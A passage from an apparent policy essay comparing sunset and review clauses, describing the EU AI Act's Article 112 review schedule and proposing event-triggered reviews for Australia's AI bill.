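The law should specify what happens if nobody acts on a review. Under a sunset clause, the rule lapses unless parliament renews it, which helps the rule's opponents whenever parliament is busy. Under an ordinary review clause, the rule continues unless parliament changes it, which helps its supporters. The choice of clause therefore affects which side bears the burden of proof, and it is easy to overlook in a long bill.

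Article 112 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to assess every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on whether the law needs new high-risk categories, more transparency duties or better supervision. A report on the whole act is due by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission must consider practical matters such as whether national authorities have enough money and staff, and propose amendments where necessary.

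Setting fixed dates for reviews is better than leaving them to a future minister's discretion, and the different intervals are sensible. But the full review comes five years after the act took effect, and the yearly one concerns uses of AI, so a sudden change in what general-purpose models can do would not by itself bring either review forward.

Australia's drafters could copy the clause but have events, as well as dates, trigger a new assessment. For example, the bill could require the minister to publish one within 60 days of a serious incident or a specified test result, and to tell parliament which assumptions had failed. The rapid review suggests that officials can meet such a deadline. The clause would complement the sixth planned duty, which makes companies adapt when the rules change, by requiring the government to check whether the rules need changing.
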